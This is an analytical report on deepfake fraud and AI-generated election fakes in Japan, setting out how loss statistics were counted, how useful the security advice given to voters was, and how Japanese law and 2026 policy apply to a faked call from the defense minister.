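Japan's losses from investment fraud rose by nearly half in 2025, to 127.47 billion yen. The Japan Times reported losses of about 127.2 billion yen for 2024, but that figure also includes romance fraud, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that these losses had not changed.

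Police elsewhere also have trouble separating AI from other methods. In July 2026 a member of Singapore's parliament asked how many reports of deepfake impersonation the police had received. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) that the police don't track this, because identifying AI-generated content usually takes a more detailed forensic examination. Investigators trying to find and freeze a bank account may have little reason to order one.

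The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints that refer to AI for the first time for 2025. It found 22,364, with more than $893 million in losses, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. Those losses were about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. Since there is no equivalent figure for 2024, the FBI's data can't show whether AI-related losses tripled.

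"AI-related" is also a wider category than deepfakes, since it can include messages and profiles written by AI, and presumably complaints about trading programs falsely advertised as using AI. But victims who never realize that a voice was artificial won't mention it. The FBI thinks its total may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams made up $632 million, or about 71 percent, of the AI-related losses, so on this point the complaints are consistent with Surfshark's news reports.

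Government impersonation is a growing crime in the United States, with or without AI. Losses in the FBI's category for it nearly doubled in 2025 to $798 million, according to *The Scam Economy* (2026) by the Consumer Federation of America. In the report, the advocacy group tries to estimate victims' total losses, including those they never report.

The group starts with a 2017 government survey in which about 14 percent of financial fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. If only 14 in 100 report, it reasons, the true losses are about 7.1 times the reported ones:

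estimated losses = reported losses ÷ share of victims who report

This multiplier raises the FBI's $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion, and the $893 million for AI to $6.3 billion. The calculation assumes that victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. That is doubtful, because someone who has lost $50 has less reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost their savings. The survey is also old and covered victims of financial fraud, while the FBI's total includes losses from ransomware and attacks on companies. The group calls its multiplier conservative, since some studies find that only 4 to 5 percent of victims report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, cites a study with a complaint rate of 4.8 percent. A lower rate would raise the estimate, but the estimate would still depend on the same assumption about average losses.

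Consumer Federation of America wrote in its press release for the report, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion." The $148.2 billion already includes that sum, because the FBI's AI complaints are part of its overall total, so adding the two would count the same losses twice.

According to the FTC, reported losses from fraud that began on social media rose by about a tenth, from $1.9 billion in 2024 to $2.1 billion in 2025, far less than the claimed tripling of deepfake losses. The agency collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown, so the real increase was probably larger. Deepfake losses could also have grown much faster than the total if fraudsters replaced older methods with deepfakes.

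| Source | Place and period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfshark, January 2026 | World, apparently January–September 2025 | Losses in news reports about deepfake fraud | $1.1 billion |
| Japanese police | Japan, 2025 | Recorded SNS-type investment fraud, with or without AI | ¥127.47 billion |
| FBI | United States, 2025 | Losses in complaints that refer to AI | $893 million |
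| Consumer Federation of America | United States, 2025 | The FBI's AI figure multiplied by 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| FTC | United States, 2025 | Reported fraud that began on social media, with or without AI | $2.1 billion |

The United States is the only country with both a Surfshark count and an official AI figure. Surfshark's November study found $705 million in US losses since 2020, less than the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 alone. Some of that gap comes from the FBI's broader definition, but news reports probably also miss a large share of American cases. The same method appears to have attributed hundreds of millions of dollars in losses to Malaysia that had no known connection to deepfakes. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so the $1.1 billion isn't a safe minimum for global losses from deepfake fraud in 2025, even though most victims never made the news.

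## Judging Surfshark's advice against what voters met

Even an accurate loss total would have done little to help a Japanese voter tell whether a campaign video was real. Surfshark's advice might have been more useful, and it should be judged separately, because a company can exaggerate a danger and still give sensible advice on avoiding it.

Little is known about Surfshark's early February advisory beyond its audience, its subject and the loss figures it cited. It is unknown whether the advisory mentioned the Koizumi calls, or exactly what it told voters to do. The closest guide is the advice in the company's other 2026 publications. One came out just before the advisory, but the others date from October and November, so they can only show whether Surfshark's usual advice would have helped in February.

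### What Surfshark recommends

In its January loss study, Surfshark asked readers whether they would question a video call from a trusted friend who urgently needed money. It told them to "remain highly cautious and distrust online content, particularly if it involves money." This is mainly advice about fraud. A voter who took it literally would also distrust a party's genuine manifesto, and the advice doesn't explain how to decide what to trust.

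Luís Costa, Surfshark's research lead, gave voters more specific advice in October. Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*, quotes him as advising anyone surprised by a video of a candidate to check whether an established news outlet is reporting on it, and to wait before sharing it if none is. He added that the clips designed to change people's votes are the ones that make them angry enough to skip this check.

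In November Tomas Stamulis, Surfshark's chief security officer, listed signs to look for in a suspected deepfake in the company's article, including unnatural movements, mismatched lighting, distorted backgrounds and lips that don't match the sound. He also advised people to consider how the content reached them, since bot accounts often spread deepfakes. He said to be careful with messages that create urgency, ask for money or arrive through unusual channels, and to verify anything doubtful through a trusted channel (the call-back check).

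### From stolen money to misled voters

Surfshark warns voters to expect deceptive deepfakes because people are losing more money to deepfake fraud. This reasoning holds only if people also use the tools of investment fraud on voters.

A weak version of the premise is easy to defend. The same software can make a celebrity appear to recommend an investment or a candidate appear to insult pensioners, so cheaper and better software helps both scammers and political deceivers. Japan saw both kinds of fake in 2023, according to the Chinese-language newsletter Totoro Forest News. In late October, a fake news report showed Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, endorsing an investment site. On 2 November, another fake video, with a Nippon TV news logo, showed him confessing to a sexual escapade. It passed two million views within a day. A newsletter is weak evidence, and this one reports no link between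 the makers of the two videos.

Better evidence comes from Canada's 2025 federal election. *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, describes Facebook advertisements that imitated news outlets such as the broadcaster CBC and promoted fraudulent investments. Some used deepfake videos styled as news reports. The researchers found more than 40 pages sharing such advertisements. Their follow-up, *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, reported that the network had grown to 83 pages within a week and was still advertising deepfaked political content to Canadians.

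These advertisements used politics at least partly to attract victims. A fraudster who uses a candidate's face to sell an investment wants the viewer's savings and may not care how the viewer votes. The Canadian case is therefore a good reason to warn people about fraud during an election, but a weaker reason to expect attempts to change their votes. CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found that people had misused AI in the 2025 elections for fraud and in attempts to change votes or reduce turnout.

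Surfshark's argument needs a stronger version of the premise, that election deepfakes increase when fraud losses do. Its own numbers don't support this. Its latest estimate of losses for 2025 is about seven and a half times its estimate for 2024, but Gibson reports that Surfshark recorded only 52 to 74 election deepfake campaigns a year from 2024 onward. That is far fewer than the losses would have predicted, though the comparison isn't clean because the number of elections varies from year to year.

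Surfshark already had better evidence for a warning to voters. In its July 2025 study, the company found reports of election deepfakes in 33 of the 87 countries that had held elections since 2023. But it apparently found none in Japan, which was a disadvantage for a Japanese audience. Among the countries ranked 11th to 20th by population, a group that includes Japan, only Turkey and Germany had a reported case.

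Japan did have at least one alleged case that month. The Nation's *2025 POLLS* describes an upper house member who complained about a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's said things the candidate had never said. Surfshark may have missed the case because it relied on media reports, or because the case came too late for the study.

Surfshark's October 2026 count covers the February election period, but Japan still isn't prominent in it. India, South Korea, Taiwan and Indonesia together had 55 incidents, or 80 percent of Asia's total, which leaves about 14 for the rest of the continent, including Japan.

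### What voters met in February

The most widely reported fake of the campaign was a broadcast by the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance that someone had altered with AI to show the party's co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, dancing together. The video had more than 1.6 million views on X, according to The Star's *Japan election*.

It is hard to know how many viewers this video deceived, because many must have taken it as a joke. But a fake can damage a politician without deceiving anyone. Totoro Forest News says many people shared the Kishida confession even though they knew it was fake, because they were angry with him and enjoyed it. Advice on recognizing deepfakes doesn't help with viewers who already know the video is fake.

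The YouTube channel featuring AI-generated grandmothers reached nearly six million views in total, which could include many repeat views by the same people. The fabricated street interviews supporting a candidate also had millions of views, according to the machine-written explanation in the OECD monitor. Neither is a deepfake in the narrow sense. Another OECD entry describes roughly 400 China-linked accounts that used AI-generated images against Takaichi, but it has no figure for how many people saw them.

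View counts show that some fakes were popular, but not how common fakes were overall. Two Japanese companies, GMO Brand Security and NABLAS, worked together to try to measure this. GMO Brand Security protects companies from impersonation and brand misuse, and NABLAS is the AI startup behind the phone-call detector mentioned earlier. They collected 3,518,661 posts, images and videos, including reposts, from X, TikTok and Facebook between 27 January and 7 February, using 1,391 election-related search terms, such as party and candidate names.

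GMO Brand Security's *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026) found no marked increase in fake AI videos and images during the campaign. The finding is more believable because the two companies that did the monitoring sell services that would seem more necessary after a surge. It also counts against The Decoder's description of voters facing a "flood" of fakes.

But the finding has serious limits. The companies left out YouTube, where the grandmothers appeared. They also started collecting on the first official day of the campaign, eight days after Takaichi announced the election. If the fakes had already multiplied by then, the sample would show a high level of fakes but no increase.

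The bigger problem is recognizing the fakes at all. Platforms re-encode images and videos on upload, which often removes metadata that might reveal where a file came from. The companies concluded that a visible watermark was the most accurate sign of AI. Someone who wants to deceive voters can crop out a watermark or use software that doesn't add one, so this method mostly finds material whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. In a separate release, GMO Brand Security (2026) describes NABLAS's role as testing what detection can and can't do. The study is more convincing on that question than on the number of fakes.

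The companies also reported that the share of AI-generated images and videos rose by up to 1.46 times. This is less alarming than it sounds, because for each platform they chose the two dates between 28 January and 7 February that gave the largest relative increase in watermarked material. Some of the watermarks belonged to media companies and individuals, so part of the increase may be unrelated to AI. They also found, more worryingly, that posts with AI-generated material tended to spread more easily on X and Facebook.

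### False claims that people believed

Ogasawara's survey came closer to measuring harm because he asked voters what they believed. About half of his 1,793 respondents had encountered at least one of the five false claims, and about 80 percent of those believed what they had encountered. If the 80 percent refers to people rather than to answers about each claim, about two in five respondents believed at least one of the claims.

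Jiji Press names three of the five claims. The best known was that foreigners buying condominiums as investments had pushed up prices. About a quarter of all respondents had come across it, and 89.6 percent of that group believed it. The other two were that Saito had said some things are more important than people, and that abolishing the Children and Family Agency would free up money for tax cuts. About 73 percent of those who had come across these claims believed them.

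It is unknown how many of the five claims involved AI. Jiji Press doesn't connect any of the three it names with AI, and two of them are simple assertions about policy that anyone could type. The false quotation from Saito could have come from a cloned voice or a misleading edit, or someone could have made it up. The 80 percent figure is therefore not evidence that deepfakes fooled Japanese voters. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had a similar experience in 2025. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, found that AI fakes were becoming more common, but simpler manipulations remained the more widespread threat.

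The survey also can't show how much the campaign changed people's minds. Someone who had blamed foreign buyers for high prices since the previous summer would count as believing false information in February. The share of people who believe false claims depends heavily on which claims a researcher chooses. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan, found in another survey that 51.5 percent of respondents believed fake news, according to The Decoder. Neither percentage is a general measure of how gullible Japanese voters are.

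### What the advice would have caught

Surfshark's advice works best against fraud. The table compares three of its instructions with the main cases from January and February. The ratings are judgments, since nobody tested the advice on people who encountered these fakes.

| Case | Look for visual faults | Check established news outlets | Watch for money, urgency or an unusual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
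| Koizumi calls | Unreliable | Little help with a private call | Yes, because of WeChat |
| Fake Kihara investment video | Unreliable | Yes, after his warning | Yes |
| Dancing party leaders | Possibly | Yes | No |
| AI-generated grandmothers | Possibly | Little help | No |
| Fabricated street interviews | Possibly | Little help, until fact-checkers respond | No |
| False claims in the Toyo survey | No, if they were only words | Mixed | No |

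The advice about unusual channels would have helped the people who received the Koizumi calls. A Japanese minister on WeChat is odd enough to justify a call to his ministry, even if the picture is perfect and nobody has mentioned money. Only part of Stamulis' warning applies, because the OECD entry on the calls mentions no request for money. Someone who waited for such a request before becoming suspicious might already have given away information.

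Stamulis starts with visual faults, but viewers miss many deepfakes and a poor connection hides them. It would be better to start with his acknowledgement that these faults are becoming harder to see and that seeing or hearing someone is no longer enough. Looking for faults also misleads people when the footage is genuine but the claim attached to it is false.

Costa's advice to check the news works for surprising videos of famous people. If two party leaders had really danced together in a campaign broadcast, newspapers would have reported it, so the lack of any report would have been good evidence that the video was false. The same reasoning fails for the street interviews. Newspapers would not normally report a passer-by's opinion of a candidate, so the lack of a report is not evidence that the interview is fake. A viewer would learn more by finding out who posted the interview and whether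 the interviewer exists.

The fake grandmothers are even harder to check because their rants were opinions, which a news outlet can't confirm or refute. It can only report that the speaker isn't real, which matters to viewers who think they are hearing from ordinary voters.

Respondents to the Toyo survey also said they had come across false information most often on television (32.7 percent), followed by news websites and apps (22.7 percent) and social media (20 percent). Those who came across it on television were the most likely to believe it, at 84.9 percent. If respondents remembered correctly, some voters who checked an established outlet would have become more confident in a false claim.

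Some respondents may have seen a program that debunked the claim and remembered only the claim. Ogasawara described television's role as a possibility and called for careful reporting of fact-checks. But his results are a problem for Surfshark's January advice to distrust online content, because voters who turned from social media to television would have moved to the source whose audience most often believed the false claims. For a claim about house prices or public spending, looking for a fact-check or the official statistics makes more sense than asking whether a familiar channel has mentioned it.

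Waiting before sharing is the most widely useful part of Costa's advice. It takes no skill, and it works whether a post is AI-generated or merely wrong. GMO Brand Security recommends the same habit. But it mainly protects other people. A voter who doesn't share a false video may still believe it on polling day, and in a twelve-day campaign the correction may come too late. Ogasawara thought false information had apparently outpaced what television and other news media could deal with.

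### Surfshark's interest

Surfshark has a commercial reason to warn people. Its Japanese press page offers journalists experts on subjects including cybercrime trends and data leak statistics. The page also has a countdown clock to make visitors hurry before a discount ends. This is ordinary marketing, although Surfshark's security chief warns people about messages that create urgency.

The company promotes the same message through paid articles. *The year-end privacy and data review*, a Tom's Guide article marked "Sponsored by Surfshark", describes antivirus and VPN providers as leading improvements in online security. The label tells readers who paid for the article, but promotion through research releases is harder to recognise. Gibson's article on election deepfakes consists of Surfshark's numbers and a quotation from its research lead, with no outside expert to question either.

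Surfshark's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt its numbers than its instructions. A larger loss figure makes its products more attractive, but people can follow the useful parts of its advice, such as phoning someone or waiting before sharing, without becoming customers.

The government's advice to voters was vaguer than Costa's. When Takaichi dissolved the lower house, Communications Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi urged voters to "verify information rather than accepting it at face value", according to The Star's *Japan government urges social media firms to swiftly remove false election info* (2026). Hayashi had no software to sell, but he didn't explain how to verify anything.

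Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) offers a better model. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity for General Election 2025 for Voters* warned about phishing and scams as well as deepfakes of candidates, which it described as a way to damage a candidate's reputation. Voters face both dangers during a campaign, so covering them in one advisory is reasonable.

### When warnings make people doubt real footage

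A warning can also do harm if it makes voters reject genuine videos. During the Japanese campaign, a candidate posted real footage of a large crowd at his rally, and the AI chatbot Grok labelled it AI-generated. The Decoder presents this as an example of the "liar's dividend", in which people use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real evidence. Donald Trump did this when he claimed genuine photos of a Kamala Harris rally were AI fakes. In the Japanese case, the error came from software rather than from a rival with something to gain, though a rival could easily have repeated it.

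John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested the effect of deepfake warnings in two online survey experiments in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). The warnings made participants more likely to think that videos were fake, including real ones, but no better at spotting manipulated videos. People in an online experiment may react differently from voters in a campaign. Deepfakes have also improved since then, but that makes a general warning even harder to act on.

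Players in Müller and Choong's game grew more suspicious of genuine voice clips. That fits this pattern but supports it only weakly, because the game didn't test warnings.

Surfshark's January advice to distrust online content is the kind most likely to have this effect, because it gives readers a reason to doubt what they see but no way to resolve that doubt. Costa's advice should do less damage, because a voter who doubted the rally footage could check it against news reports or other people's photos of the event and then believe it. Ternovski and colleagues' results don't settle whether advice like Costa's avoids this effect.

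The risk matters more if deepfakes rarely change elections. After the US midterms in November 2026, the journalist Daisuke Furuta looked for lessons for Japan's local elections next spring. In *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか。日本にも参考になる『判定』の問題* (Furuta, 2026), he found no evidence so far that AI-generated material had decided the result. A week before the vote in Maine, a fake video appeared to show a Democratic Senate candidate threatening his staff, but he won by more than seven points. In Wisconsin, a Republican House candidate posted several fake videos of his opponent and lost.

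Two races can't show that the fakes had no effect, since the margins might have been different without them. Furuta also worries that people will gradually begin to suspect real photos and find it harder to agree on facts. A general warning can add to that suspicion. Koizumi's warning carried less of this risk because he described a specific trick on one app, which gave people a reason to doubt a WeChat call from his secretary but not his speeches.

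## Reporting an impersonation and getting it stopped

Koizumi's warning may have protected people the callers had not yet reached, but it couldn't identify the callers or close their account. Doing that takes evidence, an offence the police can investigate and, usually, help from the company that runs the app. Japan adopted several measures against fakes of famous people in 2026, but nearly all of them concern advertisements or campaign material, which anyone can see and report, rather than calls like these, which only the recipients saw.

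### What the recipient can do

Someone who suspects a call was fake should save the evidence before blocking the account. The account's WeChat ID matters more than its display name or photo, which the caller can easily change. Screenshots should also show the messages and the call log, with dates and times. Tencent said in 2018 that WeChat doesn't store users' chat histories, so a recipient who deletes the conversation may destroy the only copy that police could easily get.

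A recording of the call would be the best evidence. Without one, the recipient should promptly write down what the "minister" said, how he responded to questions and what the "secretary" wanted. These details could show whether the impersonation was live or recorded.

The police consultation line, #9110, is for people who aren't sure whether they have encountered a crime. Hokkaido police recommend it in a leaflet to anyone who suspects that a celebrity in a video or advertisement is fake. Many prefectures staff the line only during office hours, so anyone who expects a fraudster to come to their door should dial 110, the emergency number. A call to #9110 isn't a formal crime report. A victim who wants an investigation can file a damage report at a police station, or a criminal complaint, which is an explicit request for prosecution.

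A victim who has lost money should call the bank first. Under a 2007 law (Act No. 133), banks can freeze an account they suspect fraudsters of using and divide what is left among the victims. Banks can't use this law to recover money the fraudsters have already withdrawn, so an hour's delay can matter. Someone who gave away a password or login code should change the password and sign out every other device.

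Recipients who lost nothing should report the call too. One odd call looks like a prank, but police may be able to work out from several reports what the callers were after.

### What the person impersonated can do

Koizumi probably had less information about the calls than the people who answered them. Unless a recipient showed him the caller's account, he had nothing to report to WeChat. He could warn the public and go to the police, and the OECD entry mentions both a warning and police involvement.

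When the fake is public, the victim can also ask the platform to remove it, though this doesn't always go smoothly. On 17 November 2026, Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, warned of a false account in her name on Threads, Meta's social network. She complained that she had even sent images of her identity documents as proof, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「本物の私のアカウントは...」小野田紀美大臣が明かした驚きの事実 Threadsに偽アカ登場「騙されないよう」* (2026).

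Suing the platform is harder still. Fraudsters have used the name and face of Yusaku Maezawa, a Japanese businessman, in investment advertisements. He sued Meta for damages and an order to stop showing them, but the Tokyo District Court ruled against him on 10 November, CBCマガジン's *なりすましの詐欺広告、SNS運営に責任はないのか？* reports. The court found that Meta had only provided the platform, and took into account that the company reviews and suspends advertisements, according to *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese fact-checking organization 日本ファクトチェックセンター.

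The judgment doesn't rule out all damages claims against platforms, and the government's position is that platforms can owe damages in some circumstances. But Koizumi would have a weaker case against Tencent than Maezawa had against Meta, because Meta sold the space where the fake Maezawa appeared, while Tencent only carried a private call.

### Which offences could cover the calls

Impersonating a minister on a private call can be a crime in Japan even if the caller never asks for money, but the offence that fits best is very minor.

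| Offence | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Fit with the calls as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (Penal Code, Article 246) | Deceiving someone into giving up property or another financial benefit | 10 years in prison | No known loss |
| Attempted fraud (Articles 246 and 250) | Starting a deception intended to obtain property | 10 years, which the court may reduce | Possible, if the callers were after money |
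| Obstruction of business (Article 233) | Using deception in a way that disrupts someone's work or risks doing so | 3 years or ¥500,000 | Possible, if the calls affected particular work |
| False statements about a candidate (Public Offices Election Act, Article 235(2)) | Making falsehoods public to stop a candidate from winning | 4 years or ¥1 million | Poor, because the calls were private |
| False identity in election communications (same act, Article 235-5) | Communicating under a false name or status to influence who wins | 2 years or ¥300,000 | Only if the callers had an electoral purpose |
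| False claim to public office (Minor Offences Act, Article 1(15)) | Claiming an office that one doesn't hold | Less than 30 days' detention or a fine of less than ¥10,000 | Good |

In Japan, a call can count as attempted fraud before anyone explicitly asks for money. In March 2018 the Supreme Court ruled on a case in which callers posing as police told a woman to withdraw her savings and expect an officer at her home. She had lost 1 million yen to fraudsters the day before. Nobody had yet asked her to hand over the savings, but the court held that the attempt had begun because the lies were part of a plan to get the money and made her much more likely to lose it.

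A few minutes of small talk with a fake Koizumi is much further from causing a loss. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the callers planned to do next, such as a script, messages between them or a later request from the secretary. The OECD entry mentions no such evidence.

Obstruction of business is easier to argue in principle, since courts have convicted people whose hoaxes wasted police time. If worried recipients tied up Koizumi's office with questions, prosecutors could make a similar case. But nobody has reported such a disruption, and a fraudster who hopes to avoid attention isn't trying to cause one.

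The election offences depend on the callers' purpose. Article 235(2) also requires the falsehood to be public, so it would fit a fake YouTube video of Koizumi better than a WeChat call. Article 235-5 covers private communications, including online ones. It would apply if the callers had posed as Koizumi to reduce his vote, but not merely because they called during a campaign.

If the callers wanted information, the offence would depend on what kind. The law on unauthorized computer access prohibits obtaining someone's password in order to break into an account. The law on specially designated secrets sets a prison term of up to ten years for obtaining such a secret by deception for a foreign country's benefit. Asking about the minister's travel plans would probably break neither law.

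That leaves the Minor Offences Act, which applies even if the caller asked for nothing, the target lost nothing and no one else heard the call. It prohibits falsely claiming a public office, which covers posing as the defense minister. It also covers the caller who posed as a secretary, if the post he claimed was a government one. The penalty is small for an operation that may have sought a large sum of money or military secrets. Police are unlikely to pursue suspects across borders for a fine of a few thousand yen.

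### The party's proposals and the government's plan

The LDP's project team on deepfakes published its proposals on fraudulent advertisements on 19 May 2026. The proposals aren't binding, but they came from the party that leads the government. The team wanted lawmakers to consider requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities and to remove fraudulent advertisements quickly when an authority reports them, with penalties for platforms that don't. It also asked for a dedicated reporting site, which wouldn't need a new law.

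The team's main evidence came from Taiwan, where platforms have had to verify advertisers since May 2025. According to Taiwanese authorities, reports of fraudulent advertisements fell from about 6,000 a week to between a few dozen and a few hundred. That drop is impressive, even though the authorities have an interest in showing that their law works. However, the team acknowledges in its proposals that fraudsters in Taiwan have partly moved to ordinary posts and simple websites. In Japan, advertisements were the first-contact channel in only about 40 percent of SNS-type investment fraud cases, so the team's proposal did not address how most victims were first contacted.

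On 21 July the cabinet adopted a digital policy plan that included several of these ideas but not the legal duties for platforms. The plan required ministries to press platforms for stronger checks, revise the guidelines on illegal content and inform platforms that they might owe damages to victims. The government would consider legislation if these measures proved insufficient.

### The August request and the takedown guidelines

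Seven ministries and agencies sent their request on 7 August to Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok Japan and X, as listed in Digital Agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026). The letters ask each company to do three things:

- verify advertisers' identity, including by electronic means such as Japan's national identity card;
- let users see who paid for an advertisement and whether it was mainly made with AI;
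- decide without delay on removal requests from the authorities and existing hotlines.

The companies were also asked to describe their measures in writing by 16 October 2026 and to report results by 16 March 2027. The letters describe the request as administrative guidance, a formal kind of advice that Japanese companies often follow but can lawfully refuse.

A hotline needs a legal reason to call an advertisement illegal. A 2025 amendment to the Penal Code extended the forgery offences in Articles 159 and 161 to more kinds of electronic document. The communications ministry's revised guideline of 6 August and the Internet Hotline Center's revised guideline of 7 August now list, as illegal content, advertisements that use a celebrity's name without permission to show false investment results. The center, which handles reports of illegal material for the police, can therefore ask platforms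 to remove these advertisements.

The center has also added a reporting form for these advertisements, according to a National Police Agency summary. Since June the police have used a system that searches YouTube for fake investment advertisements, and since July they have passed on reports from a volunteer site called "Stop Scam Ads". If fraudsters posted the fake Kihara video again as an advertisement, people could report it through the new form.

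A live conversation on WeChat fits these guidelines poorly because it isn't a document and leaves nothing online to remove. If the false secretary had sent a letter in Koizumi's name, like the letter of guarantee in the Singapore case, a forgery charge would be more plausible. The takedown system would still be of little use, since the letter would be in a private chat.

### Whether the platforms have answered

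The five companies answered questions from the communications ministry at a hearing on 25 November. The ministry had not published their presentations by the next morning, according to *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務省が大手5社から聞き取り SNS投資詐欺は9月483件まで減少* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. It is unclear whether all five companies filed the reports due on 16 October, because the article gives only the deadline.

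Their record before the request was poor. In July the ministry published the results of a review begun in November 2025. LINE Yahoo had disclosed how many removal requests it received and how many advertisements it took down. Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given adequate figures, and the review carried no penalty for incomplete answers, according to 日本時事新聞's *なりすまし詐欺広告、総務相「自主的な改善を促す」 大手4社は削除実績の開示が不十分* (2026).

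The March reports should be more informative because the ministries specified what they want each company to disclose for every authority or hotline that asks for removals: the share of requests it granted, its average response time and its reasons for refusing the rest. If the four companies leave these figures out again, that would be a strong argument for making disclosure a legal duty. At the first meeting of the ministries' new working group on 7 August, the chairman asked officials to work out the direction of such legislation in parallel, according to the minutes. But on 17 November Communications Minister Hisayuki Fujii still spoke of encouraging voluntary improvement and announced no new rules.

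Police recorded about half as many cases of SNS-type investment fraud in July as in March. That drop came before the ministries sent their letters, so a fall in fraud won't by itself show that the request worked.

### Labels on AI material in elections

On 13 July 2026, Parliament passed into law the rule on labelling AI material in campaigns, and it will apply from 1 March 2027, in time for the local elections expected in April, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* (2026).

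The new Article 142-5 of the Public Offices Election Act requires anyone who distributes campaign material online to label images or video made or altered with AI. According to the ministry's outline of the law, this duty also covers material against a candidate during the campaign. The law exempts minor changes and images that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. Its wording covers images and video, so a cloned voice in an audio clip apparently needs no label.

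A revised Article 142-7 bars internet users from harming an election's fairness by publishing falsehoods about candidates. Large platforms will have to reduce the harm from false election content and publish an annual report on what they did. The ministry's draft guidelines for platforms recommend cutting off advertising income and adding warnings to AI images.

The law sets no penalty for omitting the label or breaching the new duty in Article 142-7, according to 日本時事新聞's *一般の有権者もメールで選挙運動が可能に 改正公選法、2027年3月1日施行* (2026). The existing offence in Article 235(2) still applies to people who lie publicly to defeat a candidate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) reports that Japanese media questioned whether the rules would work without penalties. The label will probably be most useful for material from parties and open supporters, who have reputations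 to lose. People who post fakes anonymously to deceive viewers have a strong reason to omit it.

The label rule wouldn't have stopped the Koizumi calls even if it had been in force. The amended text defines online distribution broadly, as sending material that appears on the recipient's screen, except by broadcasting, so the rule isn't limited to public posts. But it applies only to material for or against a candidate's election, and nothing suggests that the callers asked for votes. They were also unlikely to label their own deepfake.

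### What reaches a private call

The measures of 2026 would have done very little about the calls.

| Measure | Whom it obliges | Effect on a call like Koizumi's |
|---|---|---|
| LDP proposals, 19 May | Nobody | None; they concern advertisements |
| Government plan, 21 July | Ministries | Indirect at most, through better coordination against online fraud |
| Revised guidelines, 6 and 7 August | Nobody directly; they support removal requests | None, unless the callers also advertise |
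| Seven ministries' request, 7 August | Five companies, without legal force | None; Tencent isn't one of them |
| Election law, from 1 March 2027 | People who distribute campaign material, and large platforms | None without an electoral purpose |

Adding Tencent to the August request wouldn't have changed this, because the request covers only advertisements. LINE Yahoo did receive the request, but it wouldn't cover a LINE call impersonating a minister. Japan's law on large platforms doesn't cover one-to-one calls either, because it applies only to transmissions intended for an unspecified audience.

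Leaving private calls out makes sense because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. A rule that made apps inspect every video call for deepfakes would intrude on millions of genuine conversations and produce many false alarms.

The recipient can report the account in the app, and WeChat may suspend it. This is quick, but a fraudster can open another account, and the police still won't know who was behind the first one. To find out, they need registration details and connection records from Tencent. Japan can request these from China under a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal cases that the two countries have had since 2008. But Tencent serves users outside mainland China through a company in Singapore, so the right country to ask may depend on how the callers signed up. Chinese authorities might also be reluctant to help with a case about Japan's defense minister.

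Cooperation across borders can work when a company has its own reasons to act. In October 2026, Microsoft announced action against three services that supplied criminals with accounts and websites for phishing. *Microsoft、3つの国際的な犯罪ネットサービスを解体へ 日本狙った詐欺がきっかけ* (梅林, 2026) reports that the investigation started with information from Japan's National Police Agency about fraud aimed at Japan, and that Microsoft seized internet domains under a US court order. However, seizing domains is easier than identifying a caller, and Microsoft could go to a court in its own country.

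### The arrests of July 2026

Investigators have a better chance of catching scammers when someone has to collect the money in person. On 13 July 2026, police arrested two Taiwan-born suspects in connection with 17 million yen in cash that a woman in her eighties lost in 2025. Investigators believe a fraud group showed her deepfake videos of well-known people endorsing an investment, according to News On Japan's *AI Celebrity Deepfake Scam Suspects Arrested*.

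The two suspects allegedly collected the cash from the victim. Someone the report doesn't name had sent them instructions over social media, including a description of the victim and a reminder to erase a recording device. Both suspects were arrested and deny the allegations. Even if the police are right, the suspects may know little about who made the videos.

The Koizumi callers are not known to have left such a trail. No payment to trace or collector to arrest has been reported, and no published account identifies a suspect. Prosecutors have only one year to bring a charge for falsely claiming public office, so if that is all they can prove, the limit will expire by the end of January 2027. The limit is suspended while a suspect is outside Japan, so the case could stay legally open against callers abroad, though Japanese police would have little chance of reaching them.
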